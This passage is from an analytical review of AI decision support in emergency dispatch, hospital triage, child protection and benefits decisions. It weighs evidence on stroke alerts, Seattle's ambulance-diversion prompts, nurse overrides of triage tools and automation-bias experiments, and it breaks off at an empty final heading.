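*ESOC 2023* (2023), a press release carried by AAP, describes a Danish stroke model that researchers evaluated on calls from 2021. It identified 63.0% of strokes, compared with 52.7% for call-takers, and 24.9% of its alerts were correct, compared with 17.1% of theirs. Unlike the cardiac-arrest software, it did better than call-takers on both measures. But the call-takers never saw its output, so the evaluation did not test whether its alerts would help them. In Copenhagen, an alert with higher sensitivity than the dispatchers made no clear difference when they could see it.

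In Norway, *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) combined call transcripts with patients' medical and prescription records. The model had a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6%. It flagged 9 of 14 strokes that the emergency centre had missed, and correctly ruled out stroke in 9 of 41 cases where the centre had wrongly suspected one. These case numbers are far too small to show that the model would help.

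False alarms would be a serious problem on live calls. Strokes made up 23% of the calls in the Norwegian dataset, but they are much rarer among ordinary emergency calls. If 1 call in 100 concerned a stroke, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would raise about 25 false alarms for every stroke it found. Iversen and colleagues used a default threshold of 50% and say they still need to choose one suited to emergency calls. Their study and the Danish one are retrospective, and neither shows how a dispatcher would respond to an alert.

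### Seattle's prompts to send fewer ambulances

The Copenhagen alert is a prompt to send more help. Seattle's fire department uses software from Corti, the Danish company behind the Copenhagen research, to find callers who might need less. The software monitors all medical 911 calls and messages the dispatcher when one seems suitable for a nurse line in Texas. The live prompts began in December 2023, according to *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026).

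A wrong recommendation here leaves the caller without an ambulance. The nurse line is exempt from the city's usual response-time standards, callers may wait hours, and the city doesn't track how long they wait. In 2022 a retiree named Pamela Hogan waited more than 10 hours for an ambulance after a dispatcher sent her call to the nurse line, and was later found dead in her apartment. Her estate is suing. This happened before the prompts began, so it isn't evidence against the software, but it shows how much can go wrong after a call is diverted.

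The department says that dispatchers make the final decision and face no penalty for ignoring a prompt. This safeguard works only if dispatchers notice wrong prompts. The department has no figures to share on whether the AI has improved outcomes for callers.

More callers went to the nurse line. Corti claimed a 50% increase in a news release, but the department later corrected the figure to 32%. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of the increase the prompts caused or how many of those callers needed an ambulance. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped the prompts would lead dispatchers to use the nurse line at more similar rates, but he told a 2025 symposium that this hadn't happened. He also said that the department had validated the system and that the next step was to use it on more serious calls. That step seems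 premature given the evidence Beekman reports.

### When software answers the phone

A dispatcher who gets a bad prompt has at least heard the caller, which isn't the case when an AI agent answers the phone, as Ava does on Snohomish County's non-emergency line. Beekman reports that Kitsap County, also in Washington State, recently put an agent on its own line.

To pass an emergency to a dispatcher, a voice agent has to turn the caller's speech into usable text, recognise from the text that the matter is urgent, and connect the call while the caller is still on the line. If any step fails, a caller who doesn't realise how ill they are may not ask for a person or dial 911.

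People who ring a non-emergency line usually believe they don't have an emergency, so the dangerous calls are likely to sound routine. The Copenhagen software had trouble with similar calls, where the caller described another problem or said the patient was breathing normally. But in Copenhagen a dispatcher was also listening, and might have recognised the cardiac arrest when the software missed it.

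There is very little independent evidence on how often this happens. None of the 18 studies that Lee and colleagues reviewed tested a voice agent with real callers. The closest was a simulation of conversations between dispatchers and callers, in which a system built on language models gave appropriate advice in 91% of cases. Simulated callers are probably easier to understand than real ones.

Transcription is another weak point. In one study in the review, the best of three speech models had a word error rate (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken) of about 42%. Another team achieved a rate of about 16% by training a model on simulated French emergency calls. Commercial agents may do much better, but a vendor's own accuracy figures aren't enough to establish that.

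A centre can reduce the danger by having the agent transfer a call on fairly weak evidence of an emergency. An unnecessary transfer takes a few minutes of a dispatcher's time, which uses far fewer resources than sending an ambulance unnecessarily, so the threshold can be far lower than for a cardiac-arrest alert. But centres buy these agents because they are short of dispatchers, and each unnecessary transfer returns some of the work to the dispatchers they have.

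Emergencies that the agent misses are hard to find by checking calls at random. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 of 100,000 callers have an emergency and the agent transfers 190 of them. If a supervisor listened to a random 1,000 of the calls it didn't transfer, there would be about a 90% chance of hearing none of the 10 missed emergencies. The centre would do better to look for callers who rang 911 soon afterwards, or to match calls with ambulance and hospital records.

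Beekman reports no case of a voice agent failing to pass on an emergency, but the article is about Seattle's prompts and mentions the agents only briefly. The nearest documented failure is Babylon's symptom checker, which also dealt with patients directly and sometimes missed heart attacks. The lack of reported incidents would be more reassuring if centres checked what happened to callers the agent never transferred.

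## Hospital triage: how nurses use and overrule AI recommendations

A triage nurse can see her patient, unlike a dispatcher or a voice agent. She may notice that a man with chest pain is grey and sweating before anyone has typed anything. But she has to work fast. Agius, Cassar and colleagues (2025) watched nurses at Malta's main acute hospital deal with 55 cases in six hours, or one every six or seven minutes. Their paper, *Leveraging digital technologies to enhance patient safety*, describes nurses coping with fatigue and incomplete information, and relying on intuition.

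### From vital signs to a suggested level

The most common triage scale in the US is the five-level Emergency Severity Index. Level 1 is for patients who need immediate life-saving treatment, and level 2 is for those at high risk who shouldn't wait. The nurse sorts everyone else by how many resources, such as blood tests or scans, she expects them to need: two or more for level 3, one for level 4 and none for level 5. ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023) describes the scale as heavily dependent on intuition, with vital signs as its only objective data.

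A tool made by the diagnostics company Beckman Coulter bases its recommendations on predicted outcomes instead. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, explain that it uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, active medical problems and means of arrival. From these, a model fitted to each hospital estimates the probabilities of critical care (intensive care or death in hospital), emergency surgery and admission. If the probability of critical care or surgery passes a set threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5.

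Suppose the model puts the 60-year-old man's risk of needing critical care at 6%, and the hospital's threshold for level 2 is 5%. (Both numbers are invented.) Within seconds, the nurse's screen shows level 2 and a short explanation that his age and low oxygen level raised the estimate. She records whether she agrees and enters her own level, which is the one that counts. Unlike the Copenhagen dispatchers, she gets an explanation, so if she knows the oxygen reading came from a sensor on a cold finger, she can take it again.

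The nurse's triage level and the tool's can also differ without either being wrong. A young woman with a dislocated shoulder needs an X-ray and sedation, so the standard scale puts her at level 3. She will almost certainly go home the same day, so the tool may suggest level 4. If the nurse chooses level 3, a hospital that counts overrides would count this as one.

### What changed at three hospitals

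*Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor et al., NEJM AI, 2025) compared 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in the northeastern US from the six months before and the six months after each hospital introduced the tool. Of the patients who turned out to need critical care, nurses ranked 83.1% as high acuity (level 1 or 2) with the tool, up from 78.8% without it. They got no better at identifying patients who needed emergency surgery. The median time for a patient to reach a care area fell from 12 minutes to 8.

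Nurses caught more critically ill patients after the tool was introduced, without putting more visits in the top two levels. The visit counts in Levin and colleagues imply that there were 22,769 such visits before the tool and 22,721 after, although total visits rose by 9%. Levels 4 and 5 grew from 23.9% of visits to 35.4%, while level 3 shrank from 48.8% to 39.7%. So nurses seem to have become better at choosing which patients belonged in the top two levels, which is more than the Copenhagen alert achieved. About 17 in 100 critically ill patients still got level 3 or lower.

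A before-and-after study can't separate the tool's effects from those of anything else that changed at the same time. The rollout ran from May 2021 to April 2023, and for a hospital that started in April or May, the study compares roughly a winter with a summer. The pandemic was also changing who came to hospital. The researchers adjusted for some recorded differences, which reduced the estimated cut in median length of stay from 19 minutes to 15.6, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded ones. The tool probably caused much of the move from level 3 to levels 4 and 5, because the move is so large and so close to what the tool's design would produce. It is less certain that the tool caused the gain of about four percentage points in spotting critical illness, which could also appear if the critically ill patients in the later period were easier to recognise.

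The study also didn't follow patients after they left the emergency department, according to *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a press account that quotes the paper at length. The account reports that critically ill patients moved to critical care more than two hours sooner, and that chest pain became more common among patients ranked low. The low ranking may be right for most of those with chest pain. But the critical-care measure would miss a heart attack that doctors treated successfully on an ordinary ward, so it can't rule out that nurses ranked some of these patients too low.

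Beckman Coulter funded the study. A companion paper, Hinson, Levin and colleagues' *Enhancing Emergency Department Triage Equity With Artificial Intelligence* (2025), lists the company as an affiliation for three of its seven authors. The hospitals also had money at stake. Levin and colleagues put the rise in revenue at $15.4 million and in operating margin at $12.6 million, or only $0.9 million under a different way of counting costs. A hospital that earns more by moving patients faster has more reason to measure waiting times carefully than to look for patients whom nurses wrongly sent to the fast track.

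### Nurses who agreed and nurses who didn't

Taylor and colleagues also compared nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Nurses who usually agreed generally did better than the tool would have done alone, while nurses with lower agreement rates did worse than the tool on every measure.

If a nurse's final triage levels are more accurate than the tool's for the same patients, she must have been right more often than the tool when they differed. Overrides therefore improved accuracy on balance among nurses who usually agreed with the tool and reduced it among nurses who often disagreed, although both groups used the same kind of tool in the same three departments. A hospital that averaged the two groups together might conclude that overrides make no difference.

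Taylor and colleagues point out that the nurses who usually agreed with the tool may have been better clinicians to begin with, and so better at judging when to side with it. Getting a weak nurse to agree more often therefore might not make her a stronger one. Skilled nurses can agree with the tool more often even if they never look at its recommendations. Suppose the tool is right for 80% of patients, and its errors are unrelated to the nurse's. A nurse who ignores it and is right for 90% of patients will match its correct answer for 72% of patients, while one who ignores it and is right for 60% will match it for 48%.

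The nurses who often disagreed with the tool would have done better by accepting every recommendation, because the tool's results were better than their own. The same rule would have made their colleagues' results worse. The effect of telling nurses to "trust the tool more" is harder to predict, because a nurse might give up her good overrides and keep the bad ones. A hospital could test the instruction on randomly chosen shifts and have nurses enter their own triage level before the tool's appears. UMass Memorial Health, which is extending a triage tool called KATE to the rest of its emergency departments, had to overcome nurses' scepticism, according to TechTarget. Whether overcoming it makes patients safer depends on which nurses were sceptical, and about which patients.

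Nover and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, asked triage nurses at six hospitals to predict whether each adult patient would need admission. The nurses were right 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's didn't improve on the model alone. But a yes-or-no answer captures little of what a nurse has noticed, and admission isn't the same as urgency, since a patient with a broken hip will certainly need a bed but may be able to wait for it.

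### Moving a patient up or down

Wrongly lowering a patient's level is usually worse for that patient than wrongly raising it, because it can delay recognition of a life-threatening illness. But *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* notes that wrongly raising levels (over-triage) can worsen crowding, which is associated with worse outcomes.

The most detailed figures on the direction of overrides come from a fixed-rule system in Taiwan. *Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric trauma* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) examined 45,364 visits by injured children to six emergency departments. A computer assigned each child a level, and experienced nurses could change it if they recorded a reason. Nurses changed 1,144 levels, lowering 1,095 and raising 49.

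| Level | Children, computer's level | Children, after nurses' changes | Admitted, computer's level | Admitted, after nurses' changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most urgent) | 202 | 176 | 44.6% | 51.1% |
| 2 | 5,753 | 4,704 | 10.7% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 30,401 | 31,347 | 5.6% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 8,664 | 8,800 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 | 344 | 337 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The overall override rate was 2.5%, but nurses changed the level of about 18% of the children at level 2. The usual reason was a fast pulse or fast breathing in a child who looked well and had a minor injury. In 447 cases, the nurse attributed the abnormal reading to fear or distress. The rule used only the reading, while a nurse can tell that a toddler's heart is racing because he is screaming.

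Most of these downgrades seem to have been right. Only about 2.6% of the children whose levels nurses changed were admitted or died in the emergency department, far below the rate for level 2 as a whole. The final levels also predicted admission and emergency surgery slightly better than the computer's. However, nine of the children went to intensive care, and the published breakdown doesn't separate downgrades from upgrades. Doctors also saw the final level before deciding on treatment, which may have influenced some admissions.

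A hospital could let nurses raise a patient's level freely but ask for a colleague's quick check before they move anyone from level 2 to a less urgent level. In Taiwan, this would have added less than one check a week at each hospital for injured children, but many more for adults and sick children. Liu and colleagues suggest changing the rule so that vital signs count for less in younger children. Until then, the children's safety depends on the nurse on duty. Practice varied widely, with nurses changing 1.5% of levels at the academic centres and 4.1% at the district hospitals.

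The balance of upgrades and downgrades varies between systems. In *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety*, emergency physicians reviewed software-generated advice on a nurse phone line. Among callers who later came to an emergency department, the physicians had made the advice more urgent for 1,103 and less urgent for 1,656. Upgrades made up 40% of these changes, compared with 4% in Taiwan.

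Even raising a patient's urgency level, which looks like the safer choice, can be close to arbitrary. In *An inter-rater reliability study of a modified version of SATS*, 34 people rated the same written cases using a version of the South African Triage Scale, which runs from green, the least urgent, through yellow and orange to red. In one case, 33 of them reached green from vital signs alone. After they had considered warning signs and decided whether to raise the level by hand, 12 chose green, five yellow, six orange and 11 red. This was one of the four cases with the widest spread, but a patient like that could be rushed through or left to wait depending on who rated them.

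### Language models

Researchers have tested language models on triage many times, but mostly on written cases with no nurse using the output. EUSEM's *Doctors and nurses are better than AI at triaging patients* (2025) reported a study at Vilnius University Hospital in which ChatGPT 3.5 was right in 50.4% of cases, compared with 65.5% for nurses and 70.6% for doctors. That model was already old by then. *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation* cites a meta-analysis that put pooled accuracy at 63% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4, so the Vilnius result is mainly of historical interest.

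The largest of the later tests, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, used records of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. It compared the triage levels chosen by seven models from 2025 with those emergency physicians had assigned. The best two, DeepSeek v3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, matched the physicians in about 62% of cases. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.47. GPT-5 Instant did much worse. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, ChatGPT 4o agreed with physicians on 76.1% of children, compared with 53.1% for the nurses and 47.0% for Grok 3.

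These scores vary too much between models and hospitals to support a general conclusion, and newer models may do better. They also measure agreement with a physician, who may be wrong. If nurses match physicians only 53% of the time, either the nurses make a lot of mistakes or the correct triage level is often debatable. Comparing the assigned levels with what later happened to the patients would help determine which.

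Very few researchers have given the AI's output to staff who were treating patients. The closest study is *Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), which piloted a system called SHAKED in a large emergency department. SHAKED offers decision support, a broader task than choosing a triage level. The published summary describes the integration as safe but records a steady fall in use over four weeks. Staff may have used SHAKED less because its advice was poor, because it took too long or because they already knew what was in the advice. Only the first reason would reflect a sound judgement about its accuracy. Whatever the reason, a safety case based on how staff used such a tool in its first week could be out of date by the fourth week.

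Simulations are more encouraging. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), 35 medical providers made more correct decisions about simulated trauma patients with AI information and recommendations than with no AI support, but they were sharply divided on whether they wanted the recommendations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians also became more accurate overall with a model's help, but they sometimes abandoned a correct answer for the model's wrong one.

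### Patients the record describes poorly

A tool can use only the information someone has entered. A man who has never visited the hospital may have an empty list of medical problems, which can look the same as good health. A woman taking beta blockers, which slow the heart, may have a normal pulse while bleeding internally. Someone with dementia may be unable to say where it hurts.

These are the patients for whom an override should be most useful, provided the nurse notices what is missing. She can ask a relative, read the label on a pill bottle or see that a patient who says he is fine can't finish a sentence. In the Chinese study *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, nurses accepted that AI could speed up routine triage, but some who had used it worried about patients with complex conditions. The nurses were also vague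 about their own responsibilities when using AI. Moving triage to text removes some of the cues nurses rely on. In *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, Swedish primary care nurses who had made that change told interviewers they had lost their "clinical ear", the ability to hear urgency in a caller's voice or breathing.

Language barriers can leave both the software and the nurse with a poor description of the patient's symptoms. On the phone line, physicians changed the advice for about 44% of callers who spoke a language other than English, compared with 31% of English speakers. Only 77 callers spoke another language, and the figures don't show whether the physicians corrected the software's errors or introduced new ones. An interpreter might help these callers more than either the software or a clinician's review.

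Nurses can't spot some other errors while triaging individual patients. *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* examines whether language models rank patients differently when only the recorded demographics change. A nurse sees only one version of each patient, so she can't tell whether the tool would have given a man a higher triage level if he were white. Detecting this bias requires reviewing many cases together, which Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight.

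### A second look in the waiting room

A nurse who reassesses a waiting patient has information that neither she nor the tool had when he arrived. For example, a rise in pulse from 90 to 115 in half an hour is a warning sign, even though the first reading may have meant little on its own.

Under the usual timetable for reassessment, the more seriously a patient is under-triaged, the longer it takes to catch the mistake. In the Taiwanese system, staff reassess level 2 patients after 10 minutes, level 3 after 30, level 4 after 60 and level 5 after 120. If a nurse puts the man with chest pain at level 4 when he belongs at level 2, his next scheduled check comes 50 minutes later than it should, and staff may not catch the mistake sooner unless he or his wife asks for help. Checks are also likely to run late when the department is full, which is when patients wait longest.

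A hospital could schedule an early check for any patient whose triage level a nurse has lowered, or whose predicted risk fell just below the threshold for level 2. Software could recalculate the risk from each new set of vital signs and alert someone if it rises. But recalculating won't fill in a missing medical history, so a nurse should also ask again about symptoms and medicines. Ideally, a different nurse would do this and choose a level before seeing the old one, since she may otherwise just confirm it.

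Good evidence on how often reassessment catches a wrong triage level is hard to find, but a hospital could collect its own. If staff often raise the level later for patients whom nurses had downgraded, but rarely for patients whose AI-recommended level nurses had accepted, nurses are probably downgrading too many patients. The comparison is fair only if both groups are reassessed equally soon.

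## Automation bias: what experiments show

A hospital often can't tell from its triage records which recommendations were wrong when the nurse saw them. Researchers avoid this problem by choosing cases with known answers, inserting errors into what the software appears to recommend, and counting how often people follow the wrong advice.

### How researchers measure it

The most direct test compares people who get wrong advice with people who get none. In a hypothetical example, clinicians diagnose 75% of a set of cases correctly on their own, but only 60% when the software is wrong, so the wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 15 percentage points. Some experiments have no unaided group and compare wrong advice with correct advice instead. If correct advice raises the clinicians' accuracy to 85%, that comparison shows a gap of 25 points, but 10 of those points come from the benefit of correct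 advice.

Researchers also distinguish two kinds of error, which *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines for clinical work. A clinician makes an error of commission by following wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it, as when a nurse accepts the system's level 4 rating for a man who is grey and sweating. An error of omission is a failure to act because the system gave no prompt, as when a dispatcher misses a cardiac arrest because no alert appeared.

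To test for omission errors, an experimenter has to include cases that the software should flag but doesn't. The recent trials with clinicians mostly had the software give wrong answers, so they are little help in judging a tool like the cardiac-arrest alert, where the worry is that dispatchers will stop listening for arrests the software misses.

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. Linda Skitka and colleagues (1999) had people monitor a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events it failed to flag and followed its wrong instructions when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it. People without the aid monitored the flight better. In a systematic review focused on healthcare, Goddard and colleagues (2012) found that decision support usually improved overall performance but also introduced new errors.

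In a study of real patients' heart tracings cited by *Black Box Warning*, clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in about a quarter of cases. In 10%, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result. The clinicians caught about three quarters of the errors, which would make h roughly 75% in the formula for when review reduces harm, far higher than the 40% in the worked examples. Being able to look at the tracing themselves probably helped them a lot.

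### Clinicians who received wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the experiment with the largest effects, a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 images and rated how suspicious they looked on a standard scale. Each image appeared beside a suggested rating from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product, which the researchers had simulated. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

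| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misrated more than half the images when the suggestion was wrong. Some of the drop in accuracy comes from losing good advice, but the table has no column for unaided readings to show how much. The middle column also suggests under-reliance, since radiologists chose a different rating for roughly one image in five even when the suggested one was correct.

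A hospital would probably soon stop using a product that was wrong 30% of the time. It's hard to say which way such a high error rate biases the result. Frequent errors give readers more chances to become suspicious, whereas they might not be watching for mistakes from a tool that is wrong once a month.

A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals did include a baseline without AI advice. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, correct AI advice raised the probability of a correct decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since a tenfold rise in probability would require a very low starting point). Wrong advice reduced accuracy to significantly below the baseline, so at least some of the harm in these experiments comes from the wrong advice itself rather than the lack of good advice.

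Language models raise a further worry because they can produce fluent arguments for wrong answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. According to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial, 44 physicians worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or ones containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT. Under the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, assessors graded the answers without knowing who had received which advice. The physicians exposed to errors scored significantly lower on a composite measure of diagnostic reasoning.

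The 20-hour course did not make these physicians immune to automation bias. Because every participant had taken it, the trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it. It also had no group without ChatGPT, so the size of the harm remains uncertain, as described above. GPT-4o is now an old model, but this matters less than usual because the researchers planted the errors. A newer model would make fewer mistakes of its own, and it might explain the remaining ones more convincingly.

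### Explanations and citations

Showing clinicians the software's reasons, so that they can spot bad ones, does not reliably prevent automation bias. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations can occasionally increase trust in wrong recommendations.

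Citations may make physicians more likely to follow a language model's advice, whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model. When physicians were initially wrong and the model was right, they switched to the correct answer 34% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation and 77% if it had one. When they were initially right and the model was wrong, they kept their answer 92% of the time without a citation and 35% with one.

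A citation raised accuracy by 43 percentage points when the model was right and the physician was wrong, but lowered it by 57 points when the reverse was true. On these figures, citations improve accuracy only if the model is right in more than about 57% of the disagreements where one side has the correct answer. A good model may well exceed that. However, the citations made physicians more likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong, and didn't help them tell the difference. The researchers also don't seem to have assigned citations at random, so answers that had one may have been more convincing for other reasons.

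Changing working conditions may reduce automation bias more than adding explanations does. *Computer Says No* (2021) cites research in which a lower mental workload reduced the bias, and notes that people who expect to answer for a decision examine it more thoroughly. De-Arteaga and colleagues also cite evidence that accountability reduces the bias, and that time pressure and complex tasks can increase it. Both sources summarise other people's experiments, and neither shows how large the effects would be in a busy emergency department.

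### Dutch citizens and officials

Assessing automation bias in benefits decisions requires evidence about officials. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested two of these biases in three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. They later called for behavioural research on AI in government that takes these biases seriously, in *Public Administration Meets Artificial Intelligence*.

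In the first experiment, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. The algorithm group followed the prediction no more often than the expert group, so the experiment found no sign that people defer to machines in particular. The second and third experiments gave the same result.

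Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that they had found no automation bias. Their comparison measures something narrower than the clinical trials do, because both groups received advice that the other evidence contradicted. The result shows that advice labelled as an algorithm's had no more authority than advice from a human expert. Both groups could still have followed the advice too often. A caseworker who approves a wrong refusal because she trusts the software does the same damage even if she would have trusted a colleague's note just as much.

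Other experiments have had mixed results on whether people prefer advice from machines. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people relied more on advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it, for example when forecasting which songs would be popular. *Computer Says No* reports that people often prefer human recommendations.

The second Dutch experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background, to test for selective adherence (following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype). Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Again, it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. If human reviewers accept harsh recommendations about one group and question them about another, their overrides can make a system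 unfair even if the recommendations were even-handed.

The civil servants did not show this pattern. They took part shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch authorities wrongly pursued families for fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and to biased software. Some summaries omit the civil servants because an early version of the paper covered only the first two experiments.

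That explanation is plausible, but the experiments can't confirm it. The officials had different training and jobs from the earlier participants, and they took part at a different time. After months of headlines about discrimination, some may also have guessed the purpose of a question about a minority teacher. If the scandal caused the effect, the effect could fade as people forget the scandal, and officials in other countries may never have shown it. Repeating the experiment with Dutch officials some years later, or with officials elsewhere, would help decide between these explanations.

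### The child protection trial in more detail

All these participants judged invented cases or worked in a simulation. Grimon and Mills instead randomised access to a real tool, in the child protection trial cited earlier as evidence against Green's pessimism. The trial covered 4,681 children named in 2,832 reports to a Colorado county.

A team first heard the full allegation read aloud. If the family was in the group for which teams could use the tool, someone then looked up a score from 1 to 20. The score summarised how likely each child was to enter foster care within two years, based mainly on the family's history with the agency. The tool didn't explain the score or recommend a decision, and managers had trained the teams not to rely on it alone. The teams wrote the score down in at least 73% of cases where they could see it. They then talked until they all agreed.

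Injury-related hospital admissions fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children. In the 2026 version of the paper, that drop has a p-value of 0.068, so it is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The evidence is a little stronger for an index that combines six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, where harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Grimon and Mills chose the six components in advance, but not the method of combining them. All six improved, so a real benefit seems likely, although its size is uncertain.

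Teams with the score didn't investigate more of the high-scoring children, but they chose better which families to investigate. The children they decided not to investigate came to less harm later, and investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%. In the discussion notes, teams with the score more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words such as "new" and "prior". The score seems to have helped by saving them some of the work of piecing together a family's past, letting them focus more on what had changed.

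The trial didn't plant wrong scores, so it can't measure automation bias directly. If a misleading score reassured a team into leaving a child at risk, a good average result would hide that error. The trial does show that the gains probably outweighed any such errors.

#### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

Grimon and Mills estimated how the algorithm would have done alone, using the children whose teams had no score. They supposed that it would have investigated the 30% with the highest risk, about the same share as the teams did. Where the team had made the same choice as the algorithm would have, the outcome was known. For children whom only the teams investigated, Grimon and Mills assumed that leaving the family alone would have done no harm, which favours the algorithm. For children whom only the algorithm would have investigated, they subtracted an assumed benefit of investigation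 from the harm each child went on to suffer, and repeated the calculation for a range of benefits.

Even with that head start, the algorithm alone did somewhat worse than the teams using it across the range of benefits the paper treats as realistic. Workers using the algorithm look at least comparable to full automation, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the paper's claim that they outperform it is more a best guess than a finding.

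The trial also gives little support for the milder alternative of letting teams decide most cases but requiring an investigation at the highest scores, because teams that saw the score had already found many of the children such a rule would have caught. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams chose not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team could not see the score and about 0.1 above when it could.

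Human judgement may also have made the results fairer. The algorithm alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than the workers did unaided. But the sample is too small for firm conclusions about every group (only about 170 of the children were Black). The 2026 version also withdraws an earlier, highly significant result on health disparities because a statistics program had miscalculated it.

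The algorithm was fairly easy to improve on, though, because it couldn't take account of the allegation. A child with no history and a clear report of sexual abuse might get a low score, even though state law requires an investigation. Software that could use the allegation might be much harder for a team to improve on.

#### How far the result transfers

The teams had information the algorithm lacked, colleagues to argue with, and time. About a quarter of their discussions lasted 15 minutes or more. A triage nurse also has information the software lacks, because she can see the patient, but she usually decides alone and within minutes. The trial is therefore encouraging about what a nurse could add, but much less informative about whether she will add it on a busy night shift.

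Benefits decisions differ more fundamentally. The child protection tool gave teams a risk score and left them to decide what to do, whereas a benefits system may propose the refusal itself, so the caseworker can finish the case by agreeing. If she reads only the records the system used, she also lacks separate information like the allegation the child protection teams had. The closest match to the trial would be a benefits office where caseworkers speak to claimants and discuss difficult cases together before they see a score. The trial does not support expecting similar results from a lone reviewer with a queue of drafted refusals.

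### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The trials of language models in medicine mostly fit this pattern.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, but the physicians working with it gained very little of that advantage.

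Later results are better, but the gains are limited. *AI Consilium* summarises a second trial in which physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better, but took longer and did not automatically outperform the model. It also cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that compared getting the AI's opinion first with getting it second. Both approaches improved on conventional resources, but again did not automatically outperform the AI alone. The 46 physicians in the study of citations improved from 70.8% to 82.6% with a model's help. When they had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer only 64.3% of the time.

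These trials show that people can perform better with a tool than without it, but still worse than the tool alone. So far, the evidence on diagnosing written cases mostly suggests that a human check does not add safety.

Written cases favour the software because someone has already examined the patient, decided what to record and put it into text. This leaves the physician with no information of her own, although in practice much of her skill lies in getting it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies have used static text or structured tasks of this kind, and few have tested support during a consultation.

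Green's reading of the evidence has the same weakness. It rests partly on online experiments, including some he ran with Yiling Chen in 2019. People in those experiments predicted defendants' behaviour with the help of a risk score. They did worse than the score alone and couldn't judge their own accuracy or the score's. Grimon and Mills doubt that online experiments carry over to complex social policy decisions. Their own result suggests they are right, at least where workers have information the algorithm lacks. They cite Vaccaro and colleagues for the similar point that combining people and algorithms works better where people have more expertise in the task than the algorithm and know where their advantage lies.

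*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews studies of judges who receive risk scores when deciding on bail or sentences. Judges often override the scores, which have had at most modest effects on decisions. The review found only limited evidence on whether these overrides make decisions better or worse. A judge may override a score because it leaves out something important, or because of how the defendant looks.

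### Why the results differ

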